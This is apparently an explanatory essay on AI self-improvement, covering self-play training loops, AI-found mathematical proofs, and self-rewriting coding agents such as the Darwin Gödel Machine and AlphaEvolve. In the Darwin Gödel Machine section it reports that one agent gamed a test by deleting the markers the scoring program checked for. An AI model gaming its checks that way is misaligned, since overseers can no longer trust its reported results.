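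The interpreter is an outside check even though the model wrote the problem, because a model can easily write a program whose output it cannot predict.

R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, works on mathematics questions and has no interpreter. It starts with two copies of a base model and trains one as proposer and the other as solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the proposer earns

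1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

The proposer earns the full reward for a question if four of the solver's eight answers agree, half the reward if six agree, and nothing if all eight do. It loses points for near-duplicate questions. The solver then trains on questions where its answers were divided, and earns a reward each time it gives the most common answer.

The system judges its own answers, which creates a conflict. The proposer looks for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, but those are the questions where the most common answer is least reliable.

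*When Updating Stops Being Learning* nevertheless reports gains from both methods on two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The scores are percentages.

| Model and training | Average of seven mathematics tests | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, base model | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion, Absolute Zero | 46.5 | 52.7 |
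| 4 billion, R-Zero | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| 8 billion weights, base model | 49.3 | 51.6 |
| 8 billion, Absolute Zero | 52.7 | 60.5 |
| 8 billion, R-Zero | 54.7 | 58.2 |

The smaller model trained with Absolute Zero gained 15.5 points on MMLU-Pro, which includes questions on law and biology, although it practised only on Python programs. Its knowledge of these subjects must have come from the base model's original training text. Practice probably taught the model to reason through a question before answering, and perhaps also to finish its answers in the expected form.

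### When the problems stop being new

Wang and colleagues also ran loops of this kind for 15 rounds. They introduce their main example as a run of R-Zero on the 4-billion-weight model, but their appendices identify it as a simpler loop of their own, which checked answers against known ones. With this simpler loop, accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4, fell to 38.3% by round 8 and ended at 28.9%. With the full R-Zero method, accuracy peaked later, at 48.7% in round 9, and ended at 44.3%.

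To predict the decline before it shows up in test scores, Wang and colleagues measure how much new material each round contains. They train a small separate language model on the questions and answers from one round, then use it to score that round's text and the next round's. The score, or cost, is the average of −log(probability) per token, so text that the small model finds hard to predict costs more. Their measure of new content is:

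C = cost of this round's text − cost of last round's text

Suppose that 90% of last round's problems were algebra and 10% were geometry, and that the small model has learned only those proportions. An algebra problem then takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, to encode, and a geometry problem takes 3.32 bits, so last round's average is 0.47 bits. If this round is half algebra and half geometry, the average rises to 1.74 bits, and C, the difference between the two averages, is 1.27. If the proportions stay the same, C is zero. If the loop produces only algebra this round, C is −0.32.

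In the simpler loop, C reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods the researchers tested, including Absolute Zero and STaR, C fell below their warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

Despite its name, "learnable information gain", the measure detects only whether the text has changed. Random characters would score highly because they are very hard to predict, although nobody could learn anything from them. A C of zero also doesn't prove that nothing is left to learn, since a model may need several rounds on the same kind of problem. The measure works as a warning because these loops tend to narrow. In the simpler loop, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% in round 4 to 55.6% in round 15, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

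Grading errors can't explain that decline, because the loop graded against known answers. Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running code, also declined, from 48.3% in round 9 to 41.6% in round 15. An outside check can keep wrong answers out of the training data, but it does not keep the problems varied.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, ATRI, gives extra weight to questions and answers that are harder for the small model to predict than last round's average, and none to the rest. It also stops training once C has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. The 4-billion-weight model averaged 53.6% on the seven mathematics tests with both measures, 52.5% with the stopping rule alone, and 50.2% with neither.

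Most of the benefit therefore came from stopping in time, which a developer with spare test problems could do without the new measure. Across the six methods, stopping when accuracy on held-out problems levelled off gave an average of 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for stopping when C stayed low and 39.0% for running all 15 rounds. The measure's advantage is that it requires no test problems.

Neither kind of stopping keeps the loop improving. To do that, the researchers added questions from public mathematics collections, choosing ones that resembled those the model had failed. The model wrote the solutions itself. This raised the average to 55.7%, so new questions helped even when no one supplied the answers.

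### Learning from programs alone

Absolute Zero and R-Zero start from base models that have already learned from a huge amount of human text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed that input. They trained two small networks, a generator and a learner, that both began with random weights. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator writes a batch of short programs. The researchers add altered versions of programs that earned high rewards, and some programs from earlier rounds.
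2. A simulated computer runs the programs, and each prints a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.
4. The generator earns a reward for programs whose output suits the learner's current stage, and training makes such programs more likely.

The programming language has eight one-character instructions, plus ten abbreviations for common combinations. The program "+[.++]" adds 1 to a memory cell that starts at zero, then keeps printing the cell and adding 2 for as long as the cell isn't zero. It prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, returning to 1 after 255. The language is universal, meaning that it can express any computation given enough time and memory. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even an untrained generator can produce data.

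The reward was the hardest part to design. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was difficult to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes. They settled on a reward that compares the direction in which a new sequence would push the learner's weights with the direction in which those weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. A sequence that the learner has already mastered barely pushes the weights, and random bytes push them in directions unrelated to earlier learning, so both receive a small reward. A sequence that builds on what the learner has recently been learning receives a large one.

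Cowsik and colleagues then measured how well the learner predicted real data on which it had never trained, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code. The measure is bits per byte, where guessing evenly among all 256 values costs 8 bits and lower is better. As a comparison, they trained learners on a fixed distribution of programs, in which each instruction is drawn at random until an end symbol comes up. These are the results for models with a million weights:

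| Data | Self-play | Fixed program distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The last row is a useful control, since nothing can predict random bytes at a cost below 8 bits on average.

Both approaches could in principle produce any program, but they differ in which programs they tend to produce. The researchers drew 164 million programs from the fixed distribution and found 1,526 that printed arithmetic sequences like the one above. No program in that sample printed a Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The self-play generator, which produced about a thousand new programs per round, found all four kinds by round 512.

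It is less clear how much of this success comes from the reward. In one test, the researchers shuffled the rewards at random among the programs, so that a program's reward had nothing to do with its output. The loss on web text rose from 5.34 to 5.96, still far better than the 7.75 from the fixed distribution. About three-quarters of the advantage on web text therefore remained without a meaningful reward, and must come from some other part of the procedure, perhaps the altered and replayed programs. On photographs, only a little over a third of the advantage remained.

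### The power law and its floor

With more computation, the loss on each kind of data fell along a curve of the form:

loss = E + A × (computation)^(−α)

The loss approaches E but never reaches it, however much computation is used, and the exponent α sets how fast it approaches. For web text the fitted α is 0.123, so halving the distance to E takes about 280 times as much computation. For 8-bit speech α is 0.260, and halving the distance takes about 14 times as much. These exponents are broadly similar to published ones for models trained directly on natural data, which range from 0.048 to 0.099 for text.

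Training methods with similar exponents can still reach different levels of performance. Cowsik and colleagues fitted a separate floor for each kind of data but tabulated only the exponents, and their explanation implies that self-play has a higher floor than training on real data. The small model's 5.34 bits per byte on web text is poor, since ordinary file compression gets English text down to about 3. The curves can't rise, because each one passes through the best results for a given amount of computation or less, but they could have flattened early. The steady gains across such different kinds of data are therefore good evidence of real transfer.

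The experiment used a little natural data. Predicting program output gives no obvious way to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers picked the values that gave the lowest average loss on web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this leaked a limited amount of information about natural data. Choosing four settings from, say, eight options each would supply 12 bits, far too little to teach a model English. The researchers did the same kind of tuning for the fixed distribution, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two.

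A model that has never seen English can still get better at predicting it because some patterns occur in almost all data. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish this universal structure, such as copying, recursion and nesting, from contingent information, the facts and symbols of one particular world. They write the loss as:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has learned from, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. Self-play increases only D_u, so the term for contingent information stays constant and becomes part of the floor. That is why they expect the floor to be higher.

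The spelling of "committee" could have been different, so no amount of practice on programs will reveal it. But a learner that has discovered copying can read the word once in a document and predict most of its letters the next time. The researchers used made-up tasks to test this ability to learn from the text at hand. When they showed the learner pairs of numbers with their sums (starting again from 0 after 255), it first guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones, and was adding correctly after about eight examples. Learners trained on the fixed program distribution showed little sign of this ability.

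The equation is a proposed explanation, and nobody has measured D_u directly. It fits the data-processing inequality, under which the loop can't gain information about English from its own programs. It also fits the results of using the self-play learner as the starting point for ordinary training. A model with 24 million weights needed 320 million tokens of sound recordings to converge, compared with 496 million from a random start. The difference in loss was much smaller by the end, so self-play mainly reduced the amount of data needed. This comparison leaves out the resources used for self-play. The researchers haven't tried the method on models above 25 million weights, and they see it as a way to study universal structure, not as a replacement for natural data.

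### Practice problems for a task without a checker

A programmer may need a correct solution to a problem that has no tests. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues have the model invent related problems that do have tests and train on them before it attempts the original problem.

In one example, the target problem gives a list of numbers and a group size K. For each number, the program must find the largest divisor shared by any group of K numbers that includes it. With the list 4, 6, 9, 12 and K = 2, the answer for 9 is 3, because 9 and 12 are both divisible by 3. The proposer sets easier problems, such as finding the largest number that divides at least K items in the list, or counting how many items each possible divisor divides. It writes a solution program for each problem and runs it to produce the expected outputs for the tests. The proposer then rewrites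 the problem statement to match what the program does, so that an error in the program doesn't make the tests wrong.

The researchers used a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on recent competition problems that it solved in some attempts, but fewer than 70%. The method raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points without any way to check solutions to the target problem. Most of the gain came in the first ten training steps. A majority vote among the base model's solutions did slightly better than the method when the correct solution was the most common, but much worse when it was the second most common.

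The method's average gain was close to zero on problems that the base model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. The proposer comes from the same base model, so it may not be able to identify the smaller skills that a very hard problem requires.

### Tasks in simulated worlds

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-role design to tasks that take many steps, such as finding an object in a simulated house and putting it somewhere else. A proposer that invents such a task from a description may ask for something impossible. Explorer-Zero's proposer instead explores the simulation, carries out a task itself and then describes it. The system saves the final state, which proves that the task is possible, and the simulator checks whether the solver reaches a matching one.

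The proposer can also mark intermediate steps, and the solver earns partial credit for reaching them. Unlike in DeepSeek's method, the solver can then learn even from a group of attempts that all fail. By the end of training, 22% of attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% without partial credit.

The researchers tested models with 4 billion weights in a simulated house (ALFWorld) and on simulated science tasks (ScienceWorld), and a model with 30 billion weights in a set of simulated phone and office apps (AppWorld). Their version of R-Zero counts the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

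| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Tasks written by people | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then tasks written by people | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero works nearly as well as training on human-written tasks, and combining the two works better than either alone. But people built the simulators, which are a large input. The system also doesn't fully check that the proposer's description matches what it did. A filter confirms only that the objects and apps in the description appeared in the proposer's actions.

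In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a small interactive environment in Python, including the scoring rules, and then learns to act in it. The model also writes a hint, and its reward for designing the environment is the difference between its scores with and without the hint. If it scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without, the reward is 0.5. An impossible environment earns no reward because the hint doesn't help, and a trivial one earns none because the model doesn't need the hint.

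With a 30-billion-weight model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method with a fixed set of environments, across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Running the code guarantees that the rules apply consistently, but the model sets what they reward. SPADE also isn't self-contained, because its designer draws on documents from a large collection of human text. The team found these documents important to SPADE's success and argues that self-play without them can't produce challenges beyond the model's own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors.

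### Tasks that nobody can check

No program can decide which of two letters of condolence is better. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to do without a judge of any kind. A proposer writes a question and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers once with the hint and once without, and trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. The proposer earns a reward according to how much the hint changes the generator's view of its unaided answer:

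δ = average over tokens of [log(probability without the hint) − log(probability with the hint)]

If a typical token in the unaided answer has a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.25 with it, δ is about 0.69. The reasoning is that a hint can change the model's probabilities this much only if the question is difficult and the hint supplies something the model was missing.

The method raised scores by 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following open-ended instructions, and by 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME. However, a false hint can change a model's view as much as a true one. If the hint says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Canberra" becomes less likely, and the loop may train the generator to prefer the wrong answer. The method trains only on the half of the pairs with the smallest changes, but this doesn't test whether an answer is true. Its theoretical guarantee weakens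 as the hinted answer is worse in more of the pairs.

Most research avoids this difficulty. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies of self-play in language models and finds them concentrated in areas where a program can check the answer. The paper also tests the usual substitute for a checker, another language model acting as judge, on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead the judge. Without written criteria, nine models picked the better reply between 36% and 54% of the time on average, which is roughly chance, and with written criteria the range rose to between 64% and 84%. A solver trained for long against judges like these would probably learn to write longer and more confident replies.

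### Where the gains come from

An experiment with Explorer-Zero suggests how much the outside check contributes. When the proposer invented tasks without exploring and a majority vote decided the correct final state, the model completed 4.8% of the ScienceWorld tasks, fewer than the untrained model's 7.0%. When the proposer explored and the saved state set the target, the figure rose to 24.7%, and partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 42.9%. Exploring changes both the tasks and how the correct final state is decided, so better tasks probably account for some of the rise from 4.8% to 24.7%. Absolute Zero, SPADE and Test-Time Self-Play run code as their outside check, and without it they would have to rely on the model's own judgment.

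The base model's pretraining matters most for R-Zero and G-Zero, which have no other source of knowledge. It also influences which problems a model sets. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 questions each and gave each set a score estimating how many distinct kinds of question it contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and different models favoured different areas. Prompting with 175 human-written examples raised the score to 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the examples themselves. A small amount of human data can therefore greatly widen the range of problems a loop practises on, even if it supplies no answers.

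All these methods use extra computation, but adding more helps only while the model can still learn from the problems. In one self-training method that Yu and colleagues examined, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights improved from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, and further rounds added little or made it worse. Wang's loops followed the same pattern over a longer period.

The zero-data experiment is the clearest case of gains from computation, because its networks began with no knowledge and its programs supplied all the training data. It is also the best evidence that a system can get better at producing its own training material. Cowsik and colleagues saved copies of the generator at different stages and trained new learners from scratch on the same amount of data from each. Learners trained on programs from later stages were better at predicting text, sound and images. The generator's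 progress therefore made each token of training more valuable, as in the compounding that Good described. The compounding was limited because the method for rewarding the generator remained the one the researchers had written.

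## Mathematical results found by AI

Self-play systems practise on games or on problems made up for the purpose. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because people have wanted the answers for decades and failed to find them. Mathematicians derive theorems from a small, fixed set of axioms, so a new theorem adds no observation of the world.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, and the model that wrote the proof cannot influence the result. la diaria's *Ernesto Sábato, la inteligencia artificial y la matemática* (2026) cites a 1945 remark by Sábato, a physicist who became a novelist, that mathematics is the simplest of the sciences because mistakes in its reasoning are easy to see. A machine can therefore try millions of arguments and discard the ones that fail.

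Some results found with AI are short enough to check without proof software such as Lean. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939, says that if a polynomial formula moves the points of a space without flattening or folding the space around any point, another formula can reverse it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the conjecture for spaces of more than two dimensions. The formula he announced meets the conjecture's condition but moves two different points to the same place, so no other formula can reverse it. Anyone can confirm this by calculation, and the formula fits in a single post on X, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. Mathematicians had long known what such a formula would have to do, but nobody had found one.

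### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to proofs. The facts proved so far and the statement still to be proved take the place of the board position. Proof tactics, which are commands that carry out a piece of reasoning in Lean, take the place of moves. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). AlphaZero began with random weights, but AlphaProof's developers began with a language model that had already learned from text, and fine-tuned it on mathematics, Lean and code before starting the reinforcement learning.

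AlphaProof needed many different statements to practise on, so DeepMind used a second language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, this turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. A mistranslation does limited harm, because it is still a precise statement to practise on and Lean will not accept a faulty proof of it. The system had to find the proofs, though people supplied the original problems.

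For a very hard problem, AlphaProof trains further on only that problem and variants it generates. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this step test-time reinforcement learning. Yoshiyama's group later did something similar for programming problems without tests, but AlphaProof has the advantage that Lean can also check the solution to the original problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. The computation took several days. AlphaProof improved by training on proofs it found itself, but the problem setters already knew the answers to the Olympiad problems.

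Researchers soon applied the same combination of model and checker to open problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### The invariant subspace problem

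If you spin a globe, every point moves except those on the axis, so the line through the poles stays where it was. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that every linear transformation has one in a complex space with finitely many dimensions. The open question concerned Hilbert spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The standard example of such a space consists of endless lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total.

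A subspace is invariant under a transformation if the transformation keeps all its points inside it. For example, if a transformation moves every number in a list one place along and puts a zero at the front, the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, because they still begin with zero afterwards. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The question was whether every transformation that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found transformations without such a subspace in the 1970s and 1980s, but only in more general spaces, where distances need not come with a notion of angle.

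On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that gives a counterexample in Hilbert space. Claude built the transformation as the limit of a sequence of transformations on larger and larger finite spaces, with very small disturbances linking the copies. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* reports that the idea started from a manuscript OpenAI had posted on 27 September, which solved a weaker problem about subspaces that must also be invariant under every transformation that commutes with the given one. Claude read the manuscript on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

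For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the 3,640-line Lean proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers. It also compared the formal statement with the original problem, since a checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that this statement matches the original problem. The proof passed every check.

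The auditors also tested the file by deleting the condition that the subspace be closed, and Lean correctly rejected the proof. Without that condition, a counterexample can't exist, because every transformation has an invariant subspace made up of the finite combinations of one point and its successive images.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Some methods are faster than trying every setting, but if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases with n switches, for some fixed δ above zero.

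Refuting the hypothesis required a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Suppose one method takes 2^(0.1n) steps and another takes 2^(√n). With 100 switches, both need 2¹⁰ steps, or about a thousand. With 10,000 switches, the first needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the second 2¹⁰⁰. Both are far too many to carry out, so a refutation can be very important in theory but have little practical use.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its model had found the proof ten days earlier, and a Lean check followed the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Three scientists spent ten days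 making the proof readable. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Anthropic published a refutation within hours. Its model had reached a nearly identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The most natural explanation is that the ingredients were already in the published literature both models had learned from. But most experts in that literature treated the hypothesis as true, and Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had relied on it. Ryan Williams of MIT was a well-known sceptic, but a system that only repeated the prevailing view would have given the wrong answer.

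### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann defined a function whose zeros control the distribution of the prime numbers. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and he proposed that they are all on its middle line, at one half. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude.

The person contributed more in this case. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument and that his summary of them might make no sense.

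The full proof also followed earlier AI results on the same function. In August, Claude proved a partial result by combining published papers. Anthropic (2026) reports that the model was sceptical at first and reached the result after some encouraging prompts. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that no zeros lie within some fixed distance of the strip's edge. Until then, the region known to be free of zeros had narrowed further up the strip. *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who called the October result a colossal shock and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

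Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent tools confirmed that its main theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and separate checkers then accepted the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof a day after its release. Five days after the release, Anthropic researchers published a version of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a 265-page guide for human readers, but a central part of the reasoning still relies on the code, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026).

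Schaul had imagined a closed system that might reach this theorem from a proof checker and a growing list of lemmas. The actual proof used far more inputs, including a model trained on human text, a mathematician's choice of direction and a library that people had built over years. A human proof may also have been close. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI, and mathematicians were still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

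### How many problems

Counts across many problems are better evidence of AI's ability than a few celebrated cases, which could be lucky. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, during the wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's success does not come mainly from searching for counterexamples.

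Ranking problems by how often papers mention them favors those with large literatures, where a model has more prior work to draw on.

The count also leaves out failures. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems for its release of 6 October, mostly with a single prompt each. The prompt told the model that it was meant to resolve the problem even if it was "open". OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, so even if each settled a different problem, more than four-fifths of the attempts led to no published manuscript. Successful attempts took an average of about three hours of computing.

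### Recombination and credit

One objection is that these systems recombine human work. The mathematician Terence Tao points out that AI builds on definitions and theories that people refined over centuries, la diaria reports. Claude's August result combined published papers, and its counterexample built on another company's manuscript. On this view, the literature was the important input, and the model only assembled it.

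Two disputes over credit bear on how much AI results drew on existing work, published or unpublished. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denies all such allegations. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University asks more broadly whether the model behind the October release drew on mathematicians' private work.

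Even a small leak would matter, because naming the right one of a thousand plausible approaches to a problem takes only about 10 bits but could prevent hundreds of failed attempts. Alpöge openly gave a hint of this kind by choosing the approach for the Riemann hypothesis. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's model also had one, and its result is weaker evidence of what a model can find alone, though the model would still have had to turn the hint into a complete proof.

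The other dispute is over published work. In October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who reviewed and accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. This is direct evidence that human theory was a large input but was not enough by itself, since the people who developed it had not completed the proof.

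The reply to the objection is that the results were not in the literature. Claude's theorem on the invariant subspace problem even contradicts two preprints from 2023, in which Enflo and another mathematician, Charles Neville, each argued that every such transformation in Hilbert space has an invariant subspace.

It is also hard to argue that people gave an AI a result they had failed to notice themselves. On 24 November OpenAI published a paper by its model on the fastest possible way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Outside researchers found a second result in the paper, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). The model had shown that, for a certain kind of circuit, the number of steps needed to check whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought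 a result of that kind since the early 1970s, and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University thinks it may matter more than the paper's main theorem.

Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of reproducing the literature. People had proved the theorem decades earlier, and Claude rewrote the proof in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that human proofs skip many obvious steps, while Lean requires all of them. Supplying those steps takes a great deal of work, but the argument was already in the input. No such argument was available to copy for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

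All these proofs can fairly be described as recombination, but so can human proofs. Every proof in Lean combines axioms and rules that were there at the start. The new theorems go beyond any single paper in the training text, but not beyond what the axioms imply, and perhaps not beyond what a patient enough reader could have derived from all the papers combined.

### Whether the proofs improve the prover

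Proving a theorem does not change a model's weights. For the proof to count as self-improvement, someone would have to train the model on it, and the new version would have to prove things that the old one could not. DeepMind did this with AlphaProof, using a training method that people designed and that did not change. The results on invariant subspaces, 3-SAT and the Riemann hypothesis do not test self-improvement.

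Proofs can help later systems without any training. Claude read OpenAI's September manuscript and used it in a counterexample within six weeks. A mathematical result could also reduce the computation AI needs, since training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices. When the width of the matrices doubles, the ordinary method takes about eight times as many steps, while the method in OpenAI's October release takes less than five times as many. But the new method is not known to be faster in any real use.

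All the strongest results had an outside check. According to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), only 127 of the 722 October manuscripts came with code that a computer could verify. Woit noted within hours that some of the proofs were wrong, and the three that OpenAI later withdrew had no Lean versions. The same model had produced all the manuscripts, so its confidence was not enough to separate correct proofs from incorrect ones.

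Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that progress in areas with automatic evaluation does not transfer to tasks that need real-world experiments. Physics lies in between, since much of it is mathematics but only experiments can decide between internally consistent theories. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed.

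## AI systems in AI research and what forecasters infer

Unlike most theorems, a result in AI research can lead directly to a better model or a cheaper way of training one. AI systems now do a large part of this work at the companies that develop them, so researchers can study whether the improvements lead to further improvements and what other inputs they depend on.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

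In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never available for practical software. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced the proof with a test and called the result the Darwin Gödel Machine. It begins with a coding agent, which is a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) plus ordinary code that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

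1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the original. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the agent failed and suggests a change to the agent.
3. The agent makes that change in its own code.
4. The new agent attempts up to 200 programming tasks that come with tests. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

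After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and the ability to make several attempts and choose among them. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

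The language model's weights never changed, so the gains came from using the same model better. When the researchers had the original agent do all the rewriting, the final score was roughly 40%, which suggests that the improved agents were somewhat better at improving agents. Good's argument depends on this ability, though a ten-point difference on one benchmark shows only a small amount of it.

The tests are an outside check, but they supply little information, at most 16,000 bits from 80 agents with up to 200 pass-or-fail results each. They also measure software quality imperfectly. METR's *Notes*, a series of research updates from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers scored agents on whether they avoided inventing results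 for tools they had never run. One agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program looked for.

### AlphaEvolve and the model behind it

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs other than itself. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes edits. The system scores each new version, stores the good ones, and includes some of them in later prompts to Gemini.

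The DeepMind team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the standard method since 1969. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovered 0.7% of their computing capacity.

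AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. This made one routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A system built on one Gemini model therefore sped up the training of its successor.

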